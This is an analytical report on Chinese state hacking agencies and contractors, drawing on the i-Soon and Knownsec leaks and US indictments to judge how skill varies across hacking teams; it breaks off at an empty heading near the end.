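# Elite and Ordinary Operators in Chinese State Hacking

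## China's hacking agencies, their contractors and what counts as skill

Chinese state bodies have broken into foreign computer networks since at least 2003. They began with military and industrial secrets, and later also spied on dissidents abroad and gained footholds in power, water and telephone systems that could matter in a war. The hackers include intelligence officers, soldiers, employees of private companies and freelancers, some of whom also steal for themselves. Several analysts who have followed them for years describe a small elite and a much larger number of ordinary hackers. Whether that description is right matters most to organisations that already defend themselves well, including the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Defences that stop an intruder with a stolen password may do little against one who knows of a software flaw that nobody else has found.

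### Who orders the hacking

Three organisations direct most of China's state hacking. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), founded in 1983, gathers foreign intelligence and hunts spies at home. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) is the national police, and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed forces. *Taking a Bigger Byte* (Lin, 2026), testimony before a commission that advises the US Congress, describes a rough division of labour. MSS hackers mostly seek foreign intelligence and long-term covert access. MPS work is more closely tied to domestic control, the pursuit of critics abroad and the use of hired hackers, while the PLA seeks whatever serves military modernisation and logistics. These roles overlap. The MPS, for instance, also runs covert operations outside China, which *The Chinese Ministry of Public Security as an External Influence Agency* (Goto and Seto, 2025) traces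 through public sources.

Malachiński notes in *The hidden network* that the MSS's provincial bureaus tend to have far more staff than the ministry in Beijing, and that each tends to focus on countries its province has ties with. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities*, the Jiangsu bureau ran the hackers who targeted American and European aircraft-engine secrets between 2010 and 2015, while the bureaus in Tianjin and Guangzhou worked through local companies. Beijing supplies some of the technology. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, tied a research institute called BIETA to the MSS and judged that the institute's work on hiding data inside innocent-looking files almost certainly adds to the ministry's capabilities.

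The army used to do far more of the spying. One Shanghai unit took so few precautions that the US security company Mandiant was able to publish a thorough account of its operations in 2013. At the end of 2015 Xi Jinping, China's leader, announced a reorganisation that merged the PLA's hacking units with its electronic-warfare units, and most espionage abroad passed to the MSS. Kozy (2022), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, listed many causes. The MSS had better tradecraft, meaning the working habits that keep an intrusion hidden and hard to attribute. It also ran the office that vets software for government use, so it learned of valuable flaws early. Recruits liked that it did not require physical training or living in military dormitories. But Kozy, who had worked for the FBI, also named the PLA's repeated public exposure and the timing of a reform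 that the army had planned long before. These last two causes have little to do with hacking skill, so the move to the MSS does not by itself prove that the ministry had the better hackers.

The PLA also continued hacking. In *China's Capabilities for State-Sponsored Cyber Espionage*, Vanderlee (2022) reported from Mandiant's cases that the volume of Chinese activity fell by at least half between 2013 and 2016, and that the remaining hackers grew stealthier. Groups with apparent PLA ties now mostly operate within the region of one military command, while MSS groups operate as far away as Europe and the Americas. The PLA reorganised again in April 2024 and created a Cyberspace Force, but outsiders could not yet tell exactly what share of the work it handled.

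### Why the agencies buy from companies

Contractors are private companies or freelancers that Chinese state bodies pay for hacking, tools or stolen data. Some are publicly traded. Others are small, such as i-Soon, which reportedly had 72 employees when its internal files leaked in 2024. Small contractors often work under large ones. The market was still active in August 2026, when Kovacs (2026) reported in *US Disrupts Chinese Hacking Platform Used in Military and Critical Infrastructure Attacks* on a US operation against QTFY, a group that sells hacking services to the Chinese government and others.

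Kozy gives mostly practical reasons why agencies buy from contractors. An agency can hire expertise that its own staff lack and drop a contractor at short notice. It can also deny involvement if the victim traces the attack, because the contractor stands between the victim and the intelligence officer. But the agency loses some control. Malachiński points out that supervision weakens as contractors pass work to subcontractors, and that careless security anywhere along the chain can expose the whole operation.

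Some of these companies exist only on paper. Officers register them to rent equipment or recruit staff without revealing the state's involvement, and outsiders often cannot tell them from real businesses. This is one reason to be careful about inferring hackers' skill from their employer. Another is that hackers change employers and keep their skills, so a contractor may be more skilled than a serving officer. According to Kozy's reconstruction, Tan Dailin led a student hacking group in Sichuan, won a hacking competition in 2005, trained and worked with the PLA soon afterwards, and later took contracts from the MSS while founding technology companies.

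### What happens in an intrusion

Hackers start by finding out which of the target's machines face the internet, what software those machines run and who works for the target. To get in, they may trick an employee into opening a file or giving up a password (phishing), log in with a stolen password, or come through a supplier the target trusts. They may also use an exploit, which is code or a method that takes advantage of a software flaw. Many exploits are for edge devices, which are the firewalls, routers and VPN gateways between a private network and the internet.

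Once inside, the intruders set up a way to return, collect more passwords and permissions, and move from machine to machine until they reach what they came for. Then they copy it out, or stay and watch. They try to hide throughout, often by sending their traffic through a relay network of hijacked or rented devices, so that the victim sees a connection from somebody's home router. In April 2026 the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, published guidance with British, Australian and other partners on how several China-linked groups use such networks (NSA, 2026).

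The same people need not carry out every stage of an operation. Kozy described an intrusion into a European target in which paid contractors broke in, moved across the network with tools associated with the Russian criminal underground, and then handed the live access to MSS officers. The first half of that operation was evidence of the contractors' skill, not the officers'.

### Five abilities

"Skill" covers at least five abilities, and each leaves different evidence.

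Finding flaws is the skill that gets the attention. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before the software's maker has a fix. A known flaw is one that has been published, usually with a fix that some users have not installed. Discovering a zero-day in a serious product takes expertise, but using one may not, because attackers can get exploits from others. Vanderlee counted at least five sets of Chinese activity that used the same zero-days in Microsoft's Exchange email server in early 2021, and the exploit code had spread among Chinese groups before Microsoft issued its fix. Most of the groups that used it had presumably not found the flaws themselves.

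Building tools means writing the malware used after entry. This skill is also hard to judge, because a hacker who uses free, public tools may be unable to write better ones or may have better ones in reserve. Recorded Future (2023) reported that Chinese groups adopted public malware partly to preserve their high-end custom tools and to hinder attribution. Vanderlee also thought they used it to blend in with everyone else.

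Staying hidden takes patience. Hackers clear logs, change the dates on files and run malware only in a computer's memory so that nothing remains on the disk. Working deep inside a network also requires knowledge of the victim's own systems. In 2019 Mandiant found malware on a telecommunications company's text-message routing servers, which the hackers had set to save messages to or from chosen phones if they contained chosen keywords. The hackers needed to know where in a phone network to put the malware as well as how to write it. Rob Joyce, then a senior NSA hacker, said in 2016 that his side took the time to learn a network better than the people who designed and defended it (SecurityWeek, *NSA's Rob Joyce Explains 'Sand and Friction' Security Strategy*).

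The last ability is keeping access for years despite software updates, password changes and partial discovery by defenders. This depends on the other abilities and on discipline, since one careless login can end the access.

A team can be strong in one of these and weak in another. The hackers who used a zero-day to take over firewalls made by the security company Sophos in April 2020 had expert knowledge of the product and were very good at finding flaws, but that month at least, they were not nearly as good at staying hidden. A bug in their automation made the clean-up routine fail on some devices and left a strange value in a field that administrators could see. Sophos' *Pacific Rim timeline* records that reports reached the company on 22 April, that a fix went out the next day, and that by 24 April analysts had identified a device in the Chinese city of Chengdu on which someone had been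 rehearsing the attack since February.

Analysts can also underestimate an intruder at first. In 2018 Sophos analysts found ordinary malware on the computer that ran a wall display in an Indian subsidiary's office, and they judged the intruder fairly unsophisticated. They then followed a login key from that machine to a rootkit, software that hides an intruder deep within a system. It was large and complex, and of a kind they had not seen before.

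### Names without faces

Analysts rarely see the people behind an intrusion, so they group intrusions that share malware, methods and internet addresses into a named threat cluster. Mandiant uses "APT" and a number for clusters it believes are state-sponsored and mainly engaged in espionage, and "UNC" (uncategorised) for clusters it has only begun to follow. Other companies draw their own boundaries and choose their own names, so APT41 is also called Barium, Winnti, Wicked Panda and Wicked Spider.

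Even the people who draw such clusters are unsure how closely they match real teams. Kevin Mandia, Mandiant's founder, said in 2021 that everything the company investigated in 2010 had fallen neatly into 40 "buckets", CyberScoop reported. By 2021 there were about 2,900. Mandia added that the true number might still be 40, because hackers changed their methods so fast that a group's traces no longer matched those it had left three months earlier.

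Because hacking teams buy from the same suppliers, one team may appear as several clusters, and several teams may appear as one. Recorded Future found developers who supplied malware and exploits to both PLA and MSS groups. Sophos concluded with high confidence that researchers in Sichuan province had developed exploits which then went to several state-backed groups of differing capabilities. Sophos could match its clusters to known names such as APT41 only "with varying levels of confidence". The *Cyber Threat Overview* (2026) from ANSSI, the French state's cybersecurity agency, describes attackers of all kinds sharing tools and methods, and traces that have become harder to detect and analyse.

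A cluster's skill is hard to rate because its reputation can come from a brilliant exploit that someone outside the team wrote, or from one subcontractor's blunder.

### A small elite, or a long slope

Joyce also gave the best-known description of Chinese hackers as a large group with an elite within it. At the Aspen Cyber Summit in 2021, when he was the NSA's director of cybersecurity, Joyce said that Americans had respected Chinese hackers less four or five years earlier, when their work looked "broad, loud and noisy". But he said that with such a large resource base, "the elite in that group really are elite". The wording is from The Record's *Around the world with the NSA's cyber chief*; SecurityWeek printed almost the same sentence.

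In this report, an elite team is a group that can find and use unknown flaws, build its own tools and stay undetected in well-defended networks, whoever employs it. An ordinary operator is a hacker who relies mainly on known flaws, shared tools, phishing and stolen passwords. With these definitions, evidence can support or undermine the two-tier claim, which is that Chinese state hacking consists of a few elite teams, many ordinary operators and little in between.

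Joyce made a more limited claim based on numbers, that with enough hackers, the best of them will be very good. That would hold even if ability declined gradually from top to bottom, just as the fastest runner in a large country is usually faster than the fastest in a small one. Kozy and Vanderlee, who might also be cited for the stronger claim, were more cautious still. Kozy called the MSS's criminal contractors "relatively uneven" in capability, and told Handler (2023), in *The 5×5—China's cyber operations*, that Chinese operations were uneven in their tooling, organisation and access to the supply of flaws. Such access depends on connections as much as talent. Vanderlee wrote only that Chinese clusters "exhibit a range of skill levels".

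Dakota Cary, a China specialist on Handler's panel, came closer to describing two tiers. Cary said that a few teams used the flaws quietly in the Exchange attacks, and that the number rose sharply once the flaws became public. Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher in Zurich, makes a related distinction between the hackers who win contests and the contracted hackers who carry out intrusions. Both describe a division of work, though, and a team that receives an exploit late may still be skilled.

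Skill may instead form a continuum. John Costello, a former US cyber official on the same panel, spoke of "great variability in sophistication across the range of Chinese actors", which suggests gradual differences more than two distinct tiers. If there are two tiers, groups with one of the five abilities should usually have the others, and middling groups should be rare. A continuum should include many groups that are good at some things and poor at others, like the hackers who attacked the Sophos firewalls.

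Lin would object to grading the hackers this way, because in Lin's view the difference between quiet and noisy groups is "best explained by mission objectives rather than by competence". Some groups, on this view, want to remain in a telephone network for years, while others want a lot of data quickly and care little who finds out. Lin also counts the large-scale use of known flaws as a mature capability. This is a good reason not to treat every noisy intrusion as clumsy, but it explains only the noise that hackers are willing to make. The team behind the 2020 firewall attacks evidently did care about being detected, because it had written a clean-up routine, but the routine failed.

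## Leaked company files: i-Soon and Knownsec

On 16 February 2024, an anonymous user uploaded internal files from i-Soon, a hacking contractor headquartered in Shanghai, to the code-sharing site GitHub. Analysts who had studied Chinese hackers through traces on victims' machines could now read what some of those hackers wrote to each other at work. According to BfV's *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), a four-part analysis by Germany's domestic intelligence agency, the upload contained over 570 files, images and chat messages, including a sales presentation, staff lists, contract books, product manuals and a table of hacking operations in progress. It also contained logs from Asian telephone companies and screenshots of what looked like stolen documents, but most of the stolen data was missing.

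An early analysis, SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon*, treated the authenticity of the files as undecided, but few people doubt it now. Employees told the Associated Press that i-Soon and the Chinese police were investigating how the files leaked. Recorded Future's *Attributing i-SOON* (2024) compared the files with intrusions the company's analysts had observed. One file refers to data taken from Nepal Telecom in May 2021, the same month the analysts saw data flow from Nepal Telecom to a server controlled by hackers. A forger might have copied this from a published report, but HarfangLab's *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon’s commercial offering* has better evidence. It reports that researchers at other security companies confirmed that addresses in the files matched campaigns that had not been discussed publicly. US prosecutors charged i-Soon staff in March 2025.

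Genuine files can still give a lopsided picture. HarfangLab warned that the leaker could have removed or altered individual documents, though it saw no sign of this. Nobody has identified the leaker. HarfangLab's analyst guessed that it was a foreign hacking group, while Mei Danowski, a former intelligence analyst who writes about Chinese hackers, told Krebs on Security that it was probably a disgruntled employee. SentinelOne thought the selection seemed meant to embarrass the company. If so, the leaker would have favoured conversations that make the staff look foolish, and the files may understate their skill.

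### Staff, pay and clients

The number of i-Soon employees is uncertain. Kwiatkowski (2024) writes in *A deep dive into the I-Soon leak* that the figure of 72 comes from registration documents and that the true number at the time of the leak was about 100. Bernsen (2024) counted around 130 names on the staff lists in *Same Same, but Different*. Recorded Future found a total of 159 employees in one document, of whom 122, including all the technical staff, were in the Sichuan city of Chengdu.

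According to the sales presentation, i-Soon had more than 70 people for operations abroad, divided into a security research team, three "penetration teams" that break into networks and a support team. HarfangLab found that i-Soon's software for running a hacking team lets managers score each user by completed tasks. This would presumably favour someone who opened ten badly protected mailboxes over someone who spent the same months on one difficult network.

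Companies receive grades too. i-Soon's presentation lists it as a level 3 partner, the lowest level, of the China National Vulnerability Database, a state collection of software flaws. A level 3 company must supply at least five new flaws a year, and BfV notes that these can be "ordinary", meaning not critical. The level depends on size as well as skill, so a small company may rank low even if its staff are talented. Still, the requirement is modest for a company that advertised a research team.

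The chats describe low, stagnant wages and difficulty finding qualified people. Employees complained about long hours, and several openly discussed with their bosses how much they had just lost gambling on their phones at work. Some hoped to move to larger companies such as Qi An Xin. Even so, Bernsen found that the chief executive, Wu Haibo, claimed revenue of 70 million yuan (9.7 million dollars) for 2021 and expected to double it the next year, and that Qihoo 360, China's largest antivirus company, had invested. But the founders also repeatedly discussed flagging sales.

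Mizzima (2024) reported that most of i-Soon's customers were provincial or local police departments. The contract books also list the MSS, the PLA and other private companies. A PLA branch in Hubei and a police bureau in Haikou both wanted regular copies of particular mailboxes. The fees were low for this kind of work. The company earned 55,000 dollars for data from Vietnam's Ministry of Economy, and less for data from other ministries. BfV counted 22 products on the price list, priced from 30,000 to 800,000 yuan (about 3,500 to 103,000 euros).

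Sometimes i-Soon hacked a target first and looked for a buyer afterwards. Staff would offer clients a few of the stolen documents as a sample. They tried this with material about the NATO Secretary General, but the clients were not interested.

### What i-Soon sold

The catalogue included malware for Windows, Linux, Apple and Android devices, a Wi-Fi attack device that looks like a power outlet, a router that hides the user's location, and several systems for taking over email accounts and sorting their contents. HarfangLab's analysts compared the descriptions with software they knew and were unimpressed. They judged, with medium-to-high confidence, that the automated break-in platform was a graphical interface on top of free tools and that the router sent its traffic through Tor, a free anonymity network. A system for steering opinion on Twitter, which had alarmed the first reporters, could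 do little more than watch selected accounts and hijack some of them.

BfV was more impressed and wrote of an arsenal of "potent cyber tools". The disagreement is partly about what counts as potent, since a repackaged free tool can do a lot of damage to a victim who has not installed updates. But HarfangLab's account is the better guide to how well i-Soon could build tools, because HarfangLab checked which features matched existing software, while BfV relied largely on sales slides and manuals.

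Both noticed that people with little training could use the products. HarfangLab inferred that police and military customers were expanding their operations faster than they could find skilled staff. i-Soon also ran a training college and sent its experts to work at clients' offices. It said the college taught more than 3,000 students a year, some of them from state bodies and the police. If HarfangLab is right, many of the least skilled hackers in this case were state employees, and the contractor had the expertise.

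### Signs of a weak team

In March 2022 an engineer wrote that only four or five people in the department could break into networks. Bernsen concluded that i-Soon could not have competed on its own in China's leading hacking contest.

i-Soon depended on others for exploits. HarfangLab found almost none in the catalogue and concluded that the company could not develop them. NoSugarTech, a Chengdu start-up and competitor, let i-Soon use a flaw in the messaging service QQ and charged for each use. The founders believed that the police ministry passed on flaws from hacking contests, but these were demonstrations that someone still had to turn into working exploits. They decided to wait until finished versions spread. When a project required Linux malware, Wu and a senior employee discussed using an acquaintance's because the company had none of its own.

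i-Soon's tradecraft was also poor. Employees used an ordinary messaging service to name victims and discuss attacks, and the company ran its own operations with the same malware it sold to customers. In June 2022, one employee sent another the login for a company server, and the password was 88888888. Specialists on the region were discussing the company's activities before the leak.

i-Soon also had plain failures. One employee reported breaking into a university on the latest target list, but the boss said it was not on the list. Staff admitted losing access to some of the government data they had taken in Myanmar and South Korea. Meanwhile, i-Soon boasted to potential clients of more than ten years of such work and of its access to servers and internal networks in several countries.

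### Signs of an effective one

The victim list supports much of the boast. BfV analysed 78 entries, of which over 40 per cent were government institutions and almost a quarter were telephone companies. Many were in Hong Kong, Thailand, Taiwan, Kazakhstan, Malaysia and Mongolia. i-Soon offered 820 gigabytes from one Kazakh telephone company as a sample, along with control of the company's internal network and the ability to look up customers' call records in real time. BfV concluded that the listed intrusions were often deep and long-lasting.

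Estimates of the number of victims differ because the files do not always distinguish victims from intended targets. SentinelOne counted at least 14 governments, and Recorded Future found victims of all kinds in at least 22 countries. HarfangLab's longer list includes much of the British government, and Krebs on Security also reported that i-Soon had infiltrated British government systems. But BfV interpreted the British names as a list of possible targets, and Recorded Future called the references to Britain ambiguous. The evidence for the Asian victims is much stronger, since several appear both in i-Soon's files and in outsiders' own observations.

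Recorded Future's most important finding was that three hacking groups it had tracked were probably teams within i-Soon, or at least closely tied to it. RedHotel broke into governments and companies around the world, RedAlpha stole passwords through fake login pages, and Poison Carp attacked the phones of Tibetans. Analysts had considered them separate because their methods differed so much.

Location and malware link RedHotel to i-Soon only weakly. RedHotel seemed to work from Chengdu, as i-Soon's technical staff did, but so do many other Chinese hackers. It used ShadowPad and Winnti, malware that i-Soon sold, but Recorded Future knows of more than thirteen groups that have ShadowPad. The shared servers are stronger evidence. An i-Soon executive had registered a web address that was hosted, at different times, on the same servers as addresses belonging to Poison Carp and RedAlpha. The groups'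 victims also match i-Soon's, sometimes to the month, as with Nepal Telecom. Because i-Soon sold its tools, its customers may have done some of the hacking attributed to these groups, but that would hardly explain both the shared servers and the matching victims.

RedHotel had a fairly good reputation before the leak. Recorded Future had followed more than 100 of its control servers during 2022 and 2023 and described a mixture of commercial, shared and custom-made tools. It also thinks i-Soon was probably an original developer of ScatterBee, a wrapper that disguises ShadowPad. If so, the company could probably do more than repackage free software. HarfangLab wrote that i-Soon had trouble finding malware, but a few pages earlier it had wondered whether i-Soon might be the source of ShadowPad. Perhaps one or two good programmers worked there at some point, and the sales staff kept selling their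 work for years.

The server with the password 88888888 is hard to classify as the work of either elite or ordinary operators. Recorded Future linked its address to an attack on Comm100, a Canadian company that makes customer-service chat software. The hackers compromised Comm100 to reach its customers, which takes more planning than sending someone a fake login page.

### How one company can be both

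HarfangLab called i-Soon's methods crude and its success "dazzling", but made little effort to explain how both could be true. Several details in the leaked files help explain it.

Nobody knows how often i-Soon failed. The table of operations lists targets that the hackers got into or were working on, but there is no count of all the organisations they tried. Over ten years, a mediocre team can collect a long list of victims by trying many targets, especially if it can sell whatever it finds. The well-documented victims are mostly ministries, universities and telephone companies in Asia, and how well each defended itself is unknown. Success against them is therefore weak evidence of what i-Soon could do to an organisation with a good security team.

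The work also did not require everyone to be a skilled hacker. Four or five people who can break in, using rented exploits and bought malware, can keep many colleagues busy with phishing, maintaining access and sorting documents. Sorting was the harder problem. HarfangLab observed that nobody builds software to classify stolen email unless they have more of it than their analysts can read.

The employees may also have been comparing themselves with highly skilled hackers. Their contacts included Chengdu 404, a company whose staff the FBI has tied to APT41, and Pangu, a research team known worldwide for breaking into phones. An engineer who knows people like that may call a colleague incapable even if a provincial ministry's IT department would find that colleague capable enough. Employees at good companies also complain about their pay and co-workers.

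For these reasons, the incidental remarks in the chats are more useful than the opinions. When one senior person tells another that the company has no Linux malware, they are trying to fill an order and have little reason to lie. An engineer who writes that hardly anyone in the department is any good may want more staff or be having a bad week. The sales slides err the other way, by overstating the company's abilities. Where outsiders have been able to check the victim table, it falls somewhere between the engineer's complaint and the slides.

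i-Soon was weak at finding flaws and careless about hiding. It seems to have been better at keeping access once it had it, and its ability to build tools remains in dispute. It belongs among the ordinary operators, but some way from the bottom, and a scheme with only two tiers has no good place for it.

The leak did not stop the hacking either. Recorded Future saw RedAlpha register a new address for a fake Outlook login page on 27 February 2024, eleven days after the upload.

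### Knownsec

The next large leak came from Knownsec, a bigger and better-connected company. It has operated from Beijing since 2007 and employs over 900 people, according to Chinascope's *Major Leak Exposes Chinese Cyber Contractor’s Global Hacking Operations*. The internet company Tencent is a major investor. Costello (2026), in *The KnownSec Files*, also found state-backed investment and a subsidiary with links to the PLA's cyber units. Foreign researchers knew Knownsec mainly for ZoomEye, a search engine that scans the whole internet and records which devices respond and what software they run. Knownsec's research group, 404 Lab, looks for software flaws.

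Far fewer people have seen the Knownsec files than have seen i-Soon's. On 31 October 2025 a seller using the name t1g3r offered them on a criminal forum, with about 60 screenshots as a sample. A copy appeared on GitHub in November and soon disappeared. DomainTools' *THE KNOWNSEC LEAK* (2026) is based on 65 images, whereas Resecurity, the security company that published *Knownsec Data Breach*, acquired the complete set of more than 12,000 documents. Another seller released more files in March 2026 and offered the whole set two days later. S2W's *Overview of Chinese Cybersecurity Company Knownsec* (2026) describes the new material as mostly academic papers, product descriptions and student presentations. It did not include the originals of the most sensitive screenshots. China's Foreign Ministry said it was unaware of any breach, and the title of KELA's *Alleged Knownsec Data Leak* leaves open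 whether one occurred.

The best-documented item in the Knownsec leak is a database of foreign targets. It lists 24,241 organisations, about 379 million internet addresses and 3.5 million domain names in 26 countries and regions, sorted into sectors such as the armed forces, energy and banking. StealthMole's *KnownSec Leak* (2025) dates the figures to September 2023. Being listed does not mean an organisation was hacked. Much of the information comes from scanning, which anyone with enough servers can do. The labels are the valuable part, because a hacker can use them to find which addresses belong to a power company.

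One document uses a hypothetical case to show why a client would want the database. A flaw in a company's VPN devices has just been published, and ZoomEye finds about 100,000 of the devices online, but the hackers do not know which ones to attack. With the database, they could identify those belonging to ministries and banks before the owners installed the fix. They would be using a known flaw, as ordinary operators do, but they would work faster and choose their targets more precisely.

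Analysts disagree about how advanced Knownsec's hacking tools are. The main ones are GhostX, which steals passwords and watches infected computers, and Un-Mail, which takes over email accounts and copies their contents. DomainTools likened GhostX to the platforms of high-end state hackers and described how Knownsec's operators "typically" get into a network. But this account comes largely from product documents, which cannot show that an intrusion took place. NetAskari, an analyst who obtained the files, thought the supposed cyber weapons were regular tools of the kind that police forces buy everywhere, according to Risky Bulletin's *Another Chinese security firm has its data leaked*. NetAskari's view seems closer to the evidence, because stealing saved passwords, recording keystrokes and taking screenshots are common features, and i-Soon advertised most of them too.

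The most alarming claim about Knownsec may be a mistake. Resecurity and Risky Bulletin both wrote that the files list 95 gigabytes of Indian immigration data, three terabytes of call records from the South Korean company LG U Plus and 459 gigabytes of Taiwanese road or transport data. But CPO Magazine had already given the same three figures in its report on the i-Soon leak. Risky Bulletin also mentions a spreadsheet of 80 entities from which Knownsec took data, and R Street Institute's *What to Think About the I-Soon Chinese Hacker Contractor Leak* had already described i-Soon spreadsheets with 80 breached targets abroad. Knownsec may have obtained i-Soon's data, or both companies may have worked from a common list, but more likely somebody copied the details from one leak to the other and later writers repeated them. Without those figures, little in the published Knownsec material shows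 that the company broke into anything, although it certainly collected large amounts of data that others had stolen.

This makes the two companies hard to rank. Unlike i-Soon, Knownsec had a research group whose members, according to Resecurity, mostly have long records of finding flaws. It also had far better maps of the internet. But outsiders have partly confirmed a list of i-Soon's victims, and no list of comparable quality exists for Knownsec. Knownsec's researchers may have supplied exploits for serious intrusions, or they may have worked on defensive products and conference talks instead. Risky Bulletin called the Knownsec leak "rather benign" next to i-Soon's. Its newest files date from 2023, so they don't show what the researchers or tools can do now.

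### How far two companies can stand for the rest

Leaked files are the best source on what hackers earn, how large their teams are, what they charge and whom they buy from. Victims' machines hold almost no trace of this. BfV thought its findings on i-Soon would probably apply to other companies in the industry. That is a reasonable assumption about the market, because the leaked chats mention many rivals, suppliers and customers who faced the same prices and hired from the same universities.

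i-Soon is not representative in skill. Its chats suggest that other contractors were better, since i-Soon bought from some of them and lost employees to others. Weaker companies are also probably more likely to have their files leaked. A company whose chat logs end up on GitHub had an unhappy employee, poor security, or both. A team that was good at staying hidden in other people's networks would presumably take some care to protect its own. So even a dozen more leaks like i-Soon's would leave the best teams underrepresented.

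No similar leak has come from the state's own hacking units. The company files contain contractors' opinions of police customers and a few rumours about what the ministries possess, but no chats between MSS officers about which of their colleagues can break into a network. Further leaks may become rarer. BfV reports that the Chinese government made data about its contracts a state secret after the i-Soon leak.

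## Indictments and seizure affidavits

US court documents record what American investigators could establish about particular hackers. They cover soldiers and MSS officers as well as contractors, whereas the leaked files record what contractors told each other. Most are indictments, formal accusations that a grand jury approves after hearing only the prosecution's evidence. Others are seizure affidavits, in which an FBI agent swears to a judge that the government has good reason to seize something such as a web address. Both require less proof than a conviction at trial.

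### Soldiers

In May 2014 prosecutors in Pittsburgh charged five officers of PLA Unit 61398, the Shanghai unit that Mandiant had exposed the year before. The officers allegedly hacked five American companies and a steelworkers' union, mostly by phishing. For instance, about three weeks after the aluminium company Alcoa announced a partnership with a Chinese state-owned firm, some of its senior staff received an email that seemed to come from a board member.

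Some officers broke into networks, while others managed the web addresses that the malware connected to or tested phishing messages before colleagues sent them. A state-owned company also hired the unit to build a secret database about the steel industry, so serving soldiers sometimes worked much as contractors do. The officers made little effort to hide. One of them, Wang Dong, had put the nickname UglyGorilla into malware, and activity on the group's accounts followed Shanghai office hours, with a break for lunch.

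Soldiers could be more careful than this. In February 2020 prosecutors charged four other PLA members with stealing personal data on about 145 million Americans from the credit-reporting company Equifax in 2017. The hackers entered by an ordinary route, a known flaw that Equifax had not fixed, but then allegedly worked with considerable discipline, passing their traffic through 34 servers in nearly 20 countries and wiping log files daily.

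### Officers and their companies

The cases against MSS hackers contain more detail about supervision. In December 2018 prosecutors in New York charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, alleged members of APT10, who worked for a company in Tianjin and acted with the ministry's bureau there. From 2014 the group broke into companies that run computer systems for other businesses, and used that access to reach their clients in at least a dozen countries. It used phishing, stolen administrator passwords and customised malware. Zhu allegedly broke into networks, rented equipment and recruited other hackers, which suggests a fairly small team.

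The APT41 charges of September 2020 describe looser state control. Three of the accused held senior posts at Chengdu 404, a company whose staff i-Soon's founders knew. Prosecutors said they and their associates had attacked more than 100 organisations, partly for the state and partly for themselves. One of the three, Jiang Lizhi, allegedly told an associate that connections to the MSS would protect him unless something very big happened. The group used many published flaws in edge devices, but it also altered software companies' products so that their customers would install malware. This is among the hardest techniques in any of the indictments, because the hackers have to understand how the company builds and delivers its product.

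A less famous indictment, from July 2020, contains better evidence of where exploits come from. Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi, former classmates at a Chengdu university, had allegedly hacked for more than ten years, sometimes for their own profit and sometimes for the MSS. They relied mostly on recently published flaws. When Li could not get into the mail server of a Burmese human rights group, an MSS officer gave him a zero-day exploit for a popular browser. An analyst who saw only the resulting intrusion might have thought Li much more skilled than he was.

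In the July 2021 APT40 case, prosecutors in San Diego charged three officers of the MSS's Hainan department and one hacker, Wu Shurong. The officers allegedly managed hackers and linguists at several front companies, including Hainan Xiandun, where Wu wrote malware, broke into systems and supervised other hackers. A university in Hainan helped with payroll and benefits. The group allegedly hid stolen research in pictures, including one of a koala, and stored them on GitHub, where the traffic would look normal.

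The APT31 indictment of March 2024 names seven people and a front company in Wuhan. The accused had different positions within the operation. The Justice Department describes Cheng Feng as a contractor for the front company, but says only that Ni Gaobin and Weng Ming hacked in support of the MSS's objectives. Ni also targeted Hong Kong democracy activists and Uyghurs. The group allegedly sent more than 10,000 emails with hidden tracking links that revealed recipients' locations and devices. It also used zero-day exploits, so the same organisation did both ordinary and elite work, though the indictment does not establish that the same people did both.

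Intrusion Truth, an anonymous group of bloggers, identified several of these people and companies before the charges became public. It named Zhang Shilong in 2018, Hainan Xiandun in January 2020 and the Wuhan company in May 2023. In Hainan, the bloggers worked from nearly identical job advertisements that several supposed technology companies had posted with overlapping contact details. Whether the FBI relied on any of this is unknown. The mistake in Hainan was administrative, and whoever wrote the advertisements may not have taken part in the hacking.

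In March 2025 prosecutors in New York charged eight i-Soon employees and two MPS officers who allegedly told the company whom to hack. The company billed between 10,000 and 75,000 dollars for each mailbox it broke into, worked with at least 43 MSS or MPS bureaus, and taught police staff to hack without its help. That training supports HarfangLab's inference from the leaked files that some state customers had less expertise than their contractor.

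On the same day, prosecutors in Washington unsealed charges against two freelancers, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, whom they tied to the threat cluster APT27. They allege that Yin broke into networks and Zhou sold the stolen data, some of it through i-Soon. The Treasury Department had already accused Yin of taking part in the 2024 breach of its network. If that is true, a freelancer took part in one of the more serious intrusions of the period.

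The March 2025 defendants total 12. A White House statement of November 2026 also refers to 12 people. They may well be the same people, but the matching number is not enough to confirm it.

### Xu Zewei

Xu Zewei is one of the few of these defendants to have appeared in an American court. Italian police arrested him in Milan in July 2025 as he left a plane from China, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese state-sponsored hacker arrested on U.S. warrant*. The nine-count indictment covers intrusions between February 2020 and June 2021, some of which were part of Hafnium, the campaign against Microsoft's Exchange email server. The FBI says Hafnium compromised more than 12,700 American organisations (The Washington Times, 2026).

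Prosecutors say Xu worked for a company called Shanghai Powerock and took orders from the MSS's Shanghai bureau. In February 2020 Xu allegedly told an officer there that he had broken into a Texas university's network. Within days the officer named researchers working on COVID-19 and told Xu to get into their mailboxes. This is closer supervision than in the APT41 case. After the later Exchange intrusions, Xu and his co-defendant Zhang Yu allegedly left web shells, small programs that let an intruder return, and searched stolen mail for phrases such as "Chinese sources" and "MSS". Those searches suggest that the client wanted to find out what Americans had learned about Chinese intelligence, as well as to obtain the usual policy documents.

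Hafnium used Exchange zero-days that several Chinese groups shared, so its use of them is little evidence of Xu's own ability. Zhang is a director of a different company, Shanghai Firetech. SentinelOne reported in July 2025 that Firetech and an affiliate had applied for patents on tools for collecting data from encrypted devices and Apple computers. Nobody had connected these tools to Hafnium, so the company may have had abilities that the known intrusions did not require.

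Italy extradited Xu on 25 April 2026. *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges* (Cluley, 2026) reports that Xu pleaded not guilty in Houston two days later and maintains that the Italian police arrested the wrong man. (Silk Typhoon is Microsoft's newer name for Hafnium.) The court kept Xu in custody and set a detention hearing for 30 April, according to the Justice Department. Zhang was still at large in October, when the State Department offered 10 million dollars for information on where he was. *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese 'Hafnium' hacker* (Greig, 2026) calls Xu an official, but the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* describes him more precisely as a state-sponsored contract hacker.

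### QTFY

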